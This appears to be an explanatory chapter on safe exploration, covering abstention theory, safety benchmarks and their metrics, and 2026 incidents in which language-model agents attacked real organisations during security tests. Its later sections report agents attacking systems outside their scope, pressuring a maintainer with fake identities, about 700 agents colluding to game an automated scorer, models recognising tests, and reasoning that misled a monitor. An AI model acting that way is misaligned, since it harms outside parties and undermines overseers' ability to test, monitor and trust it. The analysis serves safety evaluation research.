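### Abstaining when nobody can help

Liaw and Plaut ask what an agent can achieve if abstaining is its only protection. Suppose the agent controls a delivery drone. Each time, it sees the weather, then either flies the drone or abstains by keeping it on the ground. Flying gives a reward of at most 1, but there is no limit on the possible loss.

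Liaw and Plaut describe each input x by n numbers, such as wind speed and temperature. They measure how unfamiliar an input is by its distance |x| from a point where flying is certainly worthwhile. They also assume that similar inputs give similar rewards. If two inputs are a distance d apart, the expected rewards for flying differ by at most s × d, where s is a fixed number. This lets the agent use what it learns about flying in one day's weather on days with similar weather.

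A short calculation shows how an agent that always flies on the first day can have infinite expected regret. Let the reward for flying be 1 − s|x|. The agent could have earned 0 by abstaining, so its expected regret on the first day is at least

s × (expected value of |x|) − 1

which is infinite if the expected distance is infinite. For example, set s to 1 and let the distance be 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. The losses are 1, 3, 7 and so on, and multiplying each by its probability gives 1/2 + 3/4 + 7/8 + …, a sum without limit. Waiting a fixed number of days before the first flight doesn't help, and neither does flying with some fixed probability. The agent has to look at the weather and stay on the ground when it is too unfamiliar.

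Caution also fails if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose the agent has T days, and the distance is T on each of them. Each flight earns 1 in the good world and 1 − sT in the bad one. The agent can't tell these worlds apart until it flies, so its chance of ever flying is the same in both. If it flies even once, it loses at least sT − 1 in the bad world, and if it never flies, it loses T in the good one. When the worlds are equally likely, its expected regret is at least the smaller of (sT − 1)/2 and T/2. If s is 1 and T is 1,000, that is 499.5. The regret grows in proportion to T, as it does for an agent that can walk away from the two buttons.

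Between these extremes, some inputs are close enough to learn from. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm draws a ball of radius ln T around the familiar point and abstains whenever an input falls outside the cells that cover it. It divides the region into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n + 2)) and keeps the average reward for flying in each cube. Inside the region, it flies unless

average reward + margin for chance + s × √n × side length < 0

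The last term allows for differences between inputs in the same cube. The agent is therefore pessimistic about inputs far from its experience but optimistic about nearby ones, where it keeps flying until the evidence shows it shouldn't. When T is 10,000, the radius is about 9.2, so the worst expected loss on a single flight is a little over 9.2 × s.

If the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the expected regret is at most of the order of

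(s + σ²) × T^((n + 1)/(n + 2)) × (ln T)^(n + 1) + T × Pr(|x| ≥ ln T)

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. The first part comes from learning inside the ball and the second from flights the agent gives up outside it. Both grow more slowly than T, because a fixed distribution puts less and less probability outside a growing ball. In the impossible case above, every input lies outside, and the second part equals T.

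Caution can still have serious drawbacks. If the chance of a distance above R is 1/R, the agent abstains on about 7% of a million days. Learning also slows sharply as the number of measurements grows, with the exponent on T rising from 2/3 for one measurement to 3/4 for two and 11/12 for ten. With two measurements and 10,000 days, the ball contains about 27,000 squares, so the agent can't visit most of them even once. Liaw and Plaut suggest using each flight to learn about neighbouring cubes as well, and extending the trusted region from places that have proved safe.

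The guarantee also protects less over a short period than the word "trusted" implies. If s is 1,000 and T is 10,000, a single flight near the edge of the ball can lose about 9,200, almost as much as the agent could earn in all 10,000 days. Designers who don't know s can't say how bad the first mistakes may be. Liaw and Plaut point out that in their model, any single loss can be made up for if T is large enough. But no number of later deliveries makes up for a drone killing someone, and they suggest studying traps as a better model of such harm.

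Their agent can also always abstain for a reward of 0. A drone on the ground can do this, but one in the air over a city can't, because hovering drains the battery and landing may hurt someone. Its designers have to make sure before take-off that it will have a safe way down from every point on the route.

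## What a fixed benchmark can and cannot show

Researchers usually compare learning agents on a benchmark, a set of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. A benchmark for exploration has to count both what the agent achieves and the harm it does, and the result depends heavily on when the counting starts. If researchers test only the finished policy, an agent that crashed a thousand times in training but never afterwards will score the same on safety as one that never crashed.

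### The island and the hidden score

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates eight safety problems with simulated worlds on grids of at most 10 by 10 squares. In the world for safe exploration, a robot on an island has to reach a goal square without entering the water. Water breaks the robot and ends the episode. The robot loses 1 point per step and gains 50 at the goal. On every step it also receives its distance from the nearest water, which it is supposed to keep above zero even while learning.

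Each world has a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that measures what the designers want. In one of the other worlds, a box stands between the agent and the goal. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports a reward of 45 but a performance of only 35 for pushing the box straight down, which leaves it in a corner permanently. It reports 43 on both for a detour that pushes the box sideways. An agent that maximizes its reward will therefore put the box in the corner, and its lower performance score will reflect the damage.

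On the island, the two functions are identical, so the hidden score adds no information. Leike, Martic and colleagues therefore counted steps into the water separately. They trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times during training. Both ignored the distance reading because neither had a way to treat it as a constraint.

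A high final score doesn't rule out a history of falls. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports an average reward of 45.98 on the island over five sets of runs, where 46 means reaching the goal in four steps. An agent could earn that score after a hundred falls or after none. A robot that stands still for all 100 steps of an episode scores −100, even though it stays dry.

### Safety Gym

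OpenAI released a larger suite, Safety Gym, in November 2019. Its 18 constrained tasks combine three robots, three jobs and either a lower or a higher density of dangers. The robots are a simple robot that turns and moves, a wheeled car and a four-legged walker. They must reach a goal, press a button or push a box while avoiding dangers such as penalized areas of floor, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. The software rearranges the layout at the start of every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorizing one route.

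Ray and colleagues, who designed the suite, score a training run on three measures: the final policy's average reward per episode, its average cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost. They limit cost to 25 per 1,000-step episode, which corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. An agent whose final policy exceeds the limit ranks below every agent whose final policy meets it, regardless of reward.

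They tested five algorithms. PPO and TRPO ignore costs. The "Lagrangian" version of each penalizes costs using an adjustable weight, the λ of constrained reinforcement learning, and CPO calculates a new penalty at every update. The table gives averages over all 18 tasks, with PPO's result set to 1.

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
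| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but earned at most a third of PPO's reward. CPO earned most of PPO's reward but broke the limit on almost every task, contradicting earlier results that favoured it. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian came close to meeting the limit but earned no reward on average, although PPO easily trained the same robot to walk.

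The last column covers all of training, so it includes harm that the final policies no longer do. Both Lagrangian methods had nearly eliminated their excess cost by the end, but in total they made about a quarter as many unsafe contacts as PPO. Even a run that meets the target of 0.025 can include 250,000 unsafe steps for the simple robot and the car, which trained for 10 million steps, and 2.5 million for the walker, which trained for 100 million. Ray and colleagues point out that standard algorithms without a memory of past events have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn from them.

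The paper uses the cost rate instead of the total cost because it makes runs of different lengths easier to compare, but acknowledges that a very long run can dilute the harm done early on. The choice also affects what counts as progress. An agent that makes 100,000 unsafe contacts in its first million steps and none in the next nine million lowers its cost rate from 0.1 to 0.01, well within the target.

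### Later suites

Safety-Gymnasium followed in 2023 with more tasks, including some that limit how fast a robot may run, and became the most widely used suite of its kind. Two suites from 2025, HASARD and SafeOR-Gym, extended constrained tasks to a first-person shooter game and to operations research. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) moved the physical simulation onto graphics processors. On three comparable tasks, Safety-Gymnasium ran at no more than 20,000 steps per second on their hardware, while CRAX reached about a million on two of them.

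CRAX has eight tasks, each with three levels of difficulty. Tomilin and colleagues trained every agent for 500 million steps and called its final policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25 over 128 test episodes. The table covers five of the eight algorithms they compared, over all 24 combinations of task and level.

| Algorithm | Share of combinations with a safe final policy | Times it earned the most reward of any safe policy |
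|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12% | 2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| PPOPID | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |

By these results, P3O looks like a strong choice for anyone who can check the final policy before using it. But the results cover only the final policy. In an appendix, Tomilin and colleagues also measure how far four of the algorithms exceeded the limit during training at the easiest level. Their measure is the average over training of

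max(cost − limit, 0) / limit

so a value of 1 means that the average excess was as large as the limit itself. P3O learned fastest of the four on average but also exceeded the limit most. In a task where a simulated humanoid has to walk without breaking a speed limit, its average excess was larger than the whole limit.

All four algorithms met the limit on that task by the end of training, but only FOCOPS stayed within it throughout. FOCOPS also learned less than the other three, and barely learned to do the task.

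A task can also be too easy to show whether an algorithm's safety method works. On two of CRAX's tasks at the easiest level, even PPO finished within the safety limit, although it ignores that limit.

Readers have to check which stage of learning a published result covers. The island experiment and Safety Gym recorded harm during training. CRAX's main results leave out such harm, though its appendix covers it for some algorithms and tasks. The *Case Study* for OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, also argues for looking at violations during training. It describes CPO and PPO-Lagrangian as pursuing the highest rewards throughout while their violations fluctuated widely. A single figure for the final policy would not show those fluctuations.

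### Perfect scores without exploration

An engineer who has seen a map of the island can write a program that makes the four moves to the goal. The program earns 46 points in its first episode and never touches the water, but it hasn't explored, because the engineer had already found the route. If someone moved the goal or the shoreline, the program might walk into the water.

Learned policies can have the same weakness. In another of their worlds, Leike and colleagues trained agents to cross a lake of lava by a bridge and then moved the bridge one square. In the new world, Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

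Safety Gym's random layouts solve part of this problem. A fixed list of moves will fail when the obstacles are in new places, so the agent needs a policy that responds to what it senses. But the layouts change only where the dangers are. A hazardous area of floor is hazardous in every episode, and each of the robot's distance sensors detects only one kind of object. An engineer could write a rule that steers the robot towards the goal and around anything the hazard sensor detects. That rule could do well in thousands of new layouts without the robot learning what a hazard does.

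To test whether an agent can discover dangers for itself, designers would have to vary the dangers as well. Suppose blue floor damages the robot in half of the worlds and is harmless in the rest, and the robot can't sense which kind of world it is in. As with the two-button panel, it can find out for itself only by taking the risk. A robot that crosses wherever the floor is harmless and is never damaged must have received the information from someone else, perhaps a designer who wrote down which floors are dangerous or a mentor who knew and took over at the right moments.

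The same reasoning applies to any requirement of zero violations from the first step. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the suite, gives the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Such a car is possible, but it would need to learn about accidents from another source, such as a simulator, records of other cars' crashes or an instructor with her own brake pedal. If a test provides no such source, no learning algorithm can meet its requirement of a perfect record.

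A score on a fixed benchmark combines the effects of an agent's caution, its ability to learn and its prior knowledge. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) isolates the effect of prior knowledge in a version of the island task. A standard learning agent given information about how safe each state was explored efficiently and found the best policy. Without that information, bad experiences early in learning made the agent overestimate the risk, and it settled on a policy that was too cautious.

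It is fair to give an agent prior knowledge, since a real robot should know everything about water that its designers can tell it. But if one agent starts with a map of the shoreline and another starts with nothing, we learn little about which explores better by comparing their scores.

### Resets and failures that nobody counts

A2C and Rainbow could fall into the water over a hundred times only because each episode began with a working robot, so the count measures how slowly they learn when falls have little consequence. Mistakes are even easier to recover from in Safety Gym, where hazardous areas are only marks on the floor. A robot can drive through one, receive a penalty of 1 per step and continue to its goal, so it can make up any loss even within an episode.

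A low cost rate in such tasks is good evidence about minor collisions but poor evidence about traps, because a policy that accepts 20 brief contacts for a faster route is sensible in Safety Gym and fatal where the first contact destroys the robot. Shaik and Venkataraman's robot tasks without resets come closer to the real problem. Researchers could go further by starting a thousand copies of an untrained agent, giving each copy one life and preventing the copies from sharing what they learn. They could then report what fraction survived and how much the survivors learned.

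Published results can also omit failures. Leike and colleagues trained each algorithm 20 times and removed the worst-performing quarter of the runs, because A2C was unstable and the bad runs made the averages noisy. This is reasonable if the question is what an algorithm can learn when training goes well. But the discarded runs may be the most informative for someone deciding whether to let the algorithm learn on a real machine.

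Published results also leave out the many failures that happen during tuning. Every learning algorithm has settings, such as how much a single update may change the policy, and developers usually choose them by trying several. Ray and colleagues tuned theirs by hand, and Tomilin and colleagues searched over a range of values for each method. Each attempt is a full training run with its own crashes, but the published cost rate covers only runs with the chosen settings. Suppose a developer tries 40 settings, of which 39 cause 100 crashes each and the last causes 5. She would report 5 crashes, but the same work with real robots would have caused 3,905.

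Developers can't skip this step, because it can change which method looks best. In CRAX's box-pushing task, lowering one general setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81. That put them ahead of FOCOPS, which had been one of the strongest methods on such tasks. Someone comparing the algorithms with the original setting would have wrongly attributed the difference to their safety methods.

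In another CRAX set-up, Tomilin and colleagues train an agent with PPO, which ignores costs, for half the training steps and then with a constrained algorithm for the other half. In one of the walking tasks, this produced better final policies than constrained training from the start. The agent had learned to walk before it had any reason to avoid the hazards on the path, so its final cost does not show what the first stage would have done to a real robot.

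### What a total cost hides

Suppose one robot touches a hot plate 20 separate times, for one step each, during a 1,000-step episode. Another drives onto the plate once and stays there for 20 consecutive steps. Both have a total cost of 20 and a cost rate of 0.02, so both meet a limit of 25.

| Measure | Clipping robot | Parked robot |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 20 | 20 |
| Separate contacts | 20 | 1 |
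| Longest run of costly steps | 1 | 20 |

An inspector can tell the clipping robot from the parked one by recording the longest run of consecutive costly steps in each episode and averaging it over many episodes. If the hazard is a hot plate, a low average is much better, since the metal may survive 20 brief touches but melt during one long one. But if the hazard is people's feet, the clipping robot may have run over 20 of them while the parked one ran over one. This average is therefore useful only when harm grows with the length of contact, so the inspector has to know what the cost stands for.

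The timing of costs during training also matters. An agent that incurs a cost of 25 in every episode has the same cost rate, 0.025, as one that incurs 0 per episode for half of training and 50 for the other half. On CRAX's measure of excess, the steady agent scores 0 and the unstable one scores 0.5, because it exceeds the limit of 25 by 100% half the time. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the cost rate can't distinguish such agents and that the unstable one is worse.

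The measure of excess has the opposite weakness, because it ignores costs below the limit. An agent with a cost of 24 in every episode and an agent with no cost both score 0, although over 10,000 episodes the first makes 240,000 more unsafe contacts. Ray and colleagues argue for counting every cost, since equal costs usually mean equal risk whether or not they exceed the limit. They also want the count to cover all of training. CRAX's measure uses the costs of policies evaluated at intervals during training, so it could miss a brief spike between evaluations. The two measures fail in different cases, so a careful researcher would report both.

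A total also depends on how the designers compare different kinds of harm. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combined all the dangers into one cost, so a step in contact with a vase counted the same as a step in contact with a gremlin. If the gremlins represent people, a robot that spends 20 steps in contact with vases gets the same safety score as one that spends 20 steps in contact with people. The software also reports the cost of each kind of contact separately, so researchers can set a stricter limit for gremlins than for vases.

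### How many clean trials are enough

Even a perfect count of failures says little about rare ones. If each trial has a probability p of failure and the trials are independent, the chance that all n trials are clean is (1 − p)^n. A statistician who sees n clean trials can rule out, with 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%. The boundary is where

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the origin of the 3/n rule and of the figure of three million clean trials to show that a failure rate is below one in a million. By the same formula, an agent that completes all of CRAX's 128 test episodes without a certain kind of failure may still fail in that way in up to 2.3% of episodes.

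An agent also needs a failure rate well below the required one to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of completing three million trials without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, it needs a failure rate of about one in 28 million. If the agent fails once, the testers need about 4.7 million trials in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim.

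A fast simulator makes it feasible to test a finished policy on three million episodes of 1,000 steps each. The test takes 50 minutes at a million steps per second and about 42 hours at 20,000 steps per second. A real robot that needed ten minutes per trial would take 57 years.

Exploration is much harder to test because each trial is a complete training run from scratch. A million test episodes with one trained policy can't show how often training goes wrong, because they all test the result of a single run. Tomilin and colleagues used ten training runs for most of their comparisons. If none of ten runs produces a disaster, the formula's upper bound on the disaster rate is still 26%. Lowering it below 1% takes about 300 runs without a disaster. On one of CRAX's simpler tasks, a run of 500 million steps took 13 minutes with PPO, so on one processor 300 runs would take 65 hours and three million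 would take 74 years.

A small number of runs can be misleading even about ordinary performance. Tomilin and colleagues repeated each experiment 20 times and found that, on two tasks, the range of uncertainty was narrower after three runs than after all 20. The first three runs happened to give similar results, with no sign that later ones would differ.

All these calculations assume that the trials resemble the situations the agent will face later and that the agent will behave the same way in both. If the simulator contains no ice, three million trials without a failure don't show how the agent will behave on ice. Leike and colleagues accept that a test suite can reveal a problem but can't prove that none exists. They recommend combining tests with formal verification, which proves properties of a program mathematically, and with methods for understanding how a trained agent makes decisions.

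### What a better test would report

A report on an exploration test should first state what the agent knew. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* does this clearly for its gridworld experiments. The agent receives the layout, the coordinates and a description of what each action does, but no safety goals, hidden rewards or explanation of what makes an action dangerous. Readers can therefore tell which facts the agent had to discover. Where possible, testers should also run the same learning algorithm with and without safety information, as in the island experiment.

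The test should cover worlds that differ in what is dangerous. For example, a warehouse robot might have time for 100 deliveries. Each delivery earns 1 by the long route, or 2 by a short cut across a blue floor. In one warehouse in 20, the blue floor is weak, and the first crossing destroys the robot and earns nothing. The robot can also use the time for one delivery to test the floor with a heavy crate.

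| Robot | Average earnings | Robots destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the long route | 100 | 0 |
| Crosses at once | 190 | 5% |
| Tests the floor first | 193 | 0 |
| Already knows which floors are weak | 195 | 0 |

If the testers use only one warehouse, its floor is probably sound. In that case, the robot that crosses at once earns 200 and looks better than the one that tests first, which earns 198. Over the whole range of warehouses, the robot that tests first earns more on average. Even then, testers need both safety records and average earnings to see which robot explores well, because safety records alone don't separate the robot that tests the floor from the one that never tries the short cut, and average earnings alone make crossing at once look almost as good as testing.

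The table also provides a fair standard of comparison, which is the most a robot could earn with the same initial knowledge. The robot that tests the floors meets this standard, although it earns about 2 less than the one that already knows them. The robot that always takes the long route falls 93 short because it never learns about the floors, and a score that counts only failures would leave out that loss.

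*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) measures something similar in simulated worlds by counting the steps on which an agent's action is worse, by more than a small margin, than the best action available to an agent that stays safe. Safety records couldn't rank the safe algorithms in the experiments, because all of them avoided every dangerous state. By this count, though, the algorithm that starts with a set of safe actions and extends it using similarities between situations made far fewer poor choices than the others. In a simulated platform game, it explored only the part of its initial safe area that it needed, while another algorithm also explored parts that led nowhere useful.

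Testers should report irreversible failures separately from recoverable harm, because averaging the two would let a thousand clean deliveries offset a destroyed robot. For recoverable harm, they can report the rate of harm, the worst episode and the longest period of contact. For irreversible harm, it is more informative to report the share of training runs that end in failure, along with the number of runs and the upper bound on the failure rate that this number supports.

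Finally, testers can keep some types of hazard secret until developers have fixed their settings. Ray and colleagues note that Safety Gym's layouts can easily be split into training and test sets, although they didn't split them. Hiding only layouts would still let developers build in knowledge of every hazard. If testers hide whole types of hazard and count the agent's first attempt at each, developers can't tune the agent to those hazards or discard its early failures. Each hidden hazard works only once, because every developer knows about it after the results are out.

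## Agents that choose their own trials and may mistake reality for a test

In most of the benchmarks above, the training method largely determines what the agent tries. A language-model agent that can run programs and use the internet chooses many of its trials itself, and may also have to work out whether the system it is testing is real. In 2026, two AI companies and a government institute reported that such agents had acted against real organisations during tests.

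### Who decides what to try

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes two kinds of exploration, using Rohin Shah's terms. In across-episode exploration, the training method makes the agent act differently in different episodes to find out what earns reward, as when it makes the warehouse robot cross the blue floor at random. In within-episode exploration, the trained policy tries to find out which environment it is in so that it can adapt, as when a trained robot tests the floor with a crate before crossing. Shah's example of within-episode exploration is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota. Its designers varied the game during training, and it would check how much health a certain monster had in the current match.

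An agent trained to maximize its reward in each episode has a reason to explore within it, because it can use what it learns before the episode ends. Exploring across episodes often lowers the current reward, so designers have to build it in, for example by making the agent take a random action with a small probability ε. Hubinger argued that research on safe exploration is really about reducing the losses from exploration across episodes. He thought this research mattered most for agents that learn in the real world, where a crash does real damage even if it provides data.

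Hubinger also argued that random exploration is fairly easy to make safe. If the policy is safe without it, designers only need an environment that tolerates random actions. They can't treat the two separately when one learned policy both explores and pursues reward. Shah objected that researchers usually call exploration safe only if the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident, and a random action can lead into a trap. Hubinger agreed and said he had meant safe on average. The difference matters where there are traps, because even a small risk on each step adds up.

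Hubinger doubted that "accidental mistake" had a clear meaning. To an engineer, almost any unintended failure is an accident. If an accident is instead something the model didn't intend, avoiding accidents just takes competence. Shah replied that he was describing how the field used the term, and that the engineer's view worked well for systems such as a self-driving car that has to learn without a single collision.

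The engineer's view is easier to use for measuring harm, because an inspector can count collisions without knowing what the model intended. For exploration across episodes, the inspector adds up the harm over all of training, as Safety Gym's cost rate does. But to study exploration within an episode, researchers have to put the trained model in unfamiliar situations and record what it tries.

Hubinger also worried that an agent might explore well in pursuit of the wrong objective, which a count of collisions doesn't address. For example, an agent trained to reach the end of a maze might instead learn to look for a green arrow that happened to be there. In a larger maze, it would explore skilfully to find the arrow, but it would have no reason to find out whether its designers wanted the arrow or the end of the maze. Shah answered that an agent uncertain about its objective would also try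 to find out what it was, because the answer would be valuable to it. Hubinger accepted this but thought it unclear how to build such an agent, what uncertainty to give it, or how to check the result.

They also disagreed about whether a model could choose to explore across episodes. Shah pointed out that standard training methods reward only what happens within an episode. Hubinger suspected that a model aware of its own training might have other reasons to explore this way, but left the question open. One of Safety Gym's developers expected the boundaries between episodes to disappear eventually, since people learn without them. Shah suggested asking instead whether the training method rewards the exploration, a question that would still make sense without episodes.

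### Commands, probes and messages

An agent with tools makes a trial whenever it runs an untested command, probes a system to see what it allows, or writes to a stranger to see how they respond. Whether anyone can undo the trial depends mostly on where it happens. If the agent deletes a file on a disposable copy of a computer, its operator can restore the copy. On a live database, a deletion is permanent unless somebody has a recent backup. A company that replaces a stolen password still can't recall the data someone copied with it.

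In one example from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a Claude model published harmful code on a public software registry during a security test. The registry removed the code after only about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

Restarting the agent doesn't undo such effects either. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an agent that left public messages and accounts on the internet, where later agents found and used them, even though each new run started afresh inside the laboratory.

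Expected harm is a poor guide on its own when an agent chooses its own trials, because the agent makes the estimate and other people bear the loss. Suppose an agent estimates that probing a stranger's server has a 1% chance of causing 50 units of damage, and expects the probe to gain 1 unit for its task. The expected loss is 0.5, so a rule that compares expected gain with expected loss approves the trial. But the server's owner gets none of the gain, hasn't agreed to the risk, and may know of a danger the agent missed, such as a hospital that depends on the server.

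A second criterion is therefore whether the trial stays within the authorised scope, meaning the systems, people and kinds of action that someone with authority has allowed. An inspector can check this against a log without estimating any probabilities. Staying in scope isn't sufficient, since an agent with permission to tidy a database can still delete the only copy of a record. If the instructions leave the scope unclear, the agent should ask or leave the system alone. If every permitted route fails, it can stop and report that it couldn't complete the task.

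### When the agent calls reality a simulation

In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The prompt described the setting as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look. A misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.

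Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to this failure and wrote that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September, it corrected that account, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It had also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, bringing the total to seven runs. It now saw two faults in the models: biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, meaning they were willing to take harmful actions to complete a task.

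The three models in the original report behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional one. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised that its target was real and stopped, but this may have been luck, because it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript. Claude Mythos 5, which published the harmful code, kept stating that its surroundings were simulated.

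These trials were wrong given the facts, though some might be excusable given what the models said they believed. To judge them by the evidence, we have to ask how sure a model needed to be that the company was simulated. If the hidden information is worth 1 and the damage from attacking a real company is 1,000, the attack is worthwhile only when the chance that the company is real is below one in a thousand. A model that is 95% sure it is in a simulation still leaves a 5% chance that the company is real, which is 50 times that limit.

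Suppose the prompt makes the agent 99.9% sure that the setting is simulated. The agent then makes some independent observations, each ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation.

| Observations | Chance that the setting is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 50% |

Even the first observation should stop the attack. Not every realistic detail is such strong evidence, because testers make exercises realistic. An agent learns more from details that testers would find hard to fake or have no reason to build, such as a host with no connection to the exercise. Models run after their training data ends, so an unexpectedly late date fits the real world as well as it fits a test, yet Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as proof of staging.

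To check for bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system. This is close to a practical test of whether the model followed the evidence, because the copies had no task to finish. The comparison is imperfect because the copies also didn't see the prompt's claim that there was no internet access, which was a good reason to expect a simulation.

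Other reruns do more to weaken the excuse that Mythos 5 mistook reality for a test. When Anthropic made it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In the original run, it had noted several times that its next step would work whether the setting was real or simulated. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

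A list of permitted targets would have made much of this uncertainty irrelevant, because an agent that attacks only the listed machines doesn't have to determine whether other machines are real. Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

### Agents that knew they were out of scope

Clear limits don't always work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. Each agent had instructions to break into a test program using one specific flaw. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs could not be broken into that way.

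About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted information about the automated scorer so that they could trick it into passing them. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and about 60 were mainly motivated by understanding it. Wijk and colleagues caution that they didn't have time to check these classifications closely. One agent declined to take part. Others often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but this rarely stopped them.

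The models chose this exploration for their own ends, much like the search for the green arrow. They worked hard to learn what would earn a passing score, although they already knew what the testers had told them to do. They were also wrong about the scorer, which never checked for the cheating they were trying to hide, so much of their effort was unnecessary even for their own purposes.

The agents also passed results from one run to another. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for others, which made little sense for an agent concerned only with its own score. A tester who treated each run as a separate trial would miss this cooperation.

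AISI's tests raise the same problem on a smaller scale. AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times and found a total of 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm. AISI couldn't determine when the agents thought they were in a test.

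The models in the last row may still be unsafe despite their clean records. They averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. That calculation also assumes independent runs, but some of these agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

### Dividing responsibility between agent and tester

In all three cases, the testers helped make the harm possible. Anthropic and its evaluation partner hadn't checked the internet connection properly or monitored the runs as they happened. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It hadn't told the agents to avoid outsiders, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of its agents impossible tasks.

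These mistakes explain how the agent was able to cause harm better than they explain why it acted as it did, since AISI saw similar actions in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the challenge as intended. Proper network isolation would have kept even a reckless agent from harming anyone outside, and a careful agent would have stopped when it met a system that might be real, even with open internet access. In Anthropic's case, either could have prevented much of the harm, so both the agent and the people responsible for its network were at fault.

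People still bear the practical consequences, because an agent can't compensate a company or answer to a court. Finding fault with the agent matters because developers then know they must change the model as well as improve the safeguards around it. Anthropic wrote in July that it was planning its fixes as if the responsibility were entirely its own. In September, it added that Claude should behave appropriately even when other protections fail.

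### What a test shows when the model recognises it

Anthropic then built simulated versions of the incidents. One was a misconfigured exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Others required the agent to probe the boundary of its sandbox, the sealed environment it runs in. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in the misconfigured exercise about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, showed the harmful behaviours about 30% of the time.

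The July review had found break-ins in only about one run in 23,500. The rates differ so much largely because the simulated versions put every agent in a situation that invited the harmful action. An ordinary average is a poor measure of how an agent behaves in such situations.

There is a further difficulty if a model can recognise a test. Suppose it recognises a share r of its tests and fails at rate a in those and at rate b in the others. The testers will observe a failure rate of

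r × a + (1 − r) × b

Suppose a model recognises 95% of its tests and never fails those, but fails 10% of the time when it thinks its actions are real. Testers will observe a failure rate of 0.5%. In real use, the rate will be 10% if the model doesn't mistake it for a test. Running more tests of the same kind won't reveal the difference. A thousand runs without a failure would normally support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%. But if the model recognised 950 of them as tests, only the other 50 are evidence of how it behaves when it thinks its actions are real, and they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 5.8%. Testers usually don't know which 50 those are.

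Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse. In Anthropic's simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. They might never do the same to a real company, but they might also mistake the real internet for a simulation, as Mythos 5 apparently did. The 30% figure is consistent with both possibilities.

Testers can't settle this just by questioning the model or reading its reasoning. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Its reasoning also misled an automated monitor that Anthropic tried on the incident. The monitor treated the setting as simulated and would have missed the attack.

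Rerunning a test with altered evidence is more informative because it can show which facts a model's behaviour depends on. For example, a model might stop when it learns that an attack is unauthorised, but not when the target looks more real. Testers still have to make the added evidence convincing, since a model that recognises it as fake is responding to what it believes is a test.

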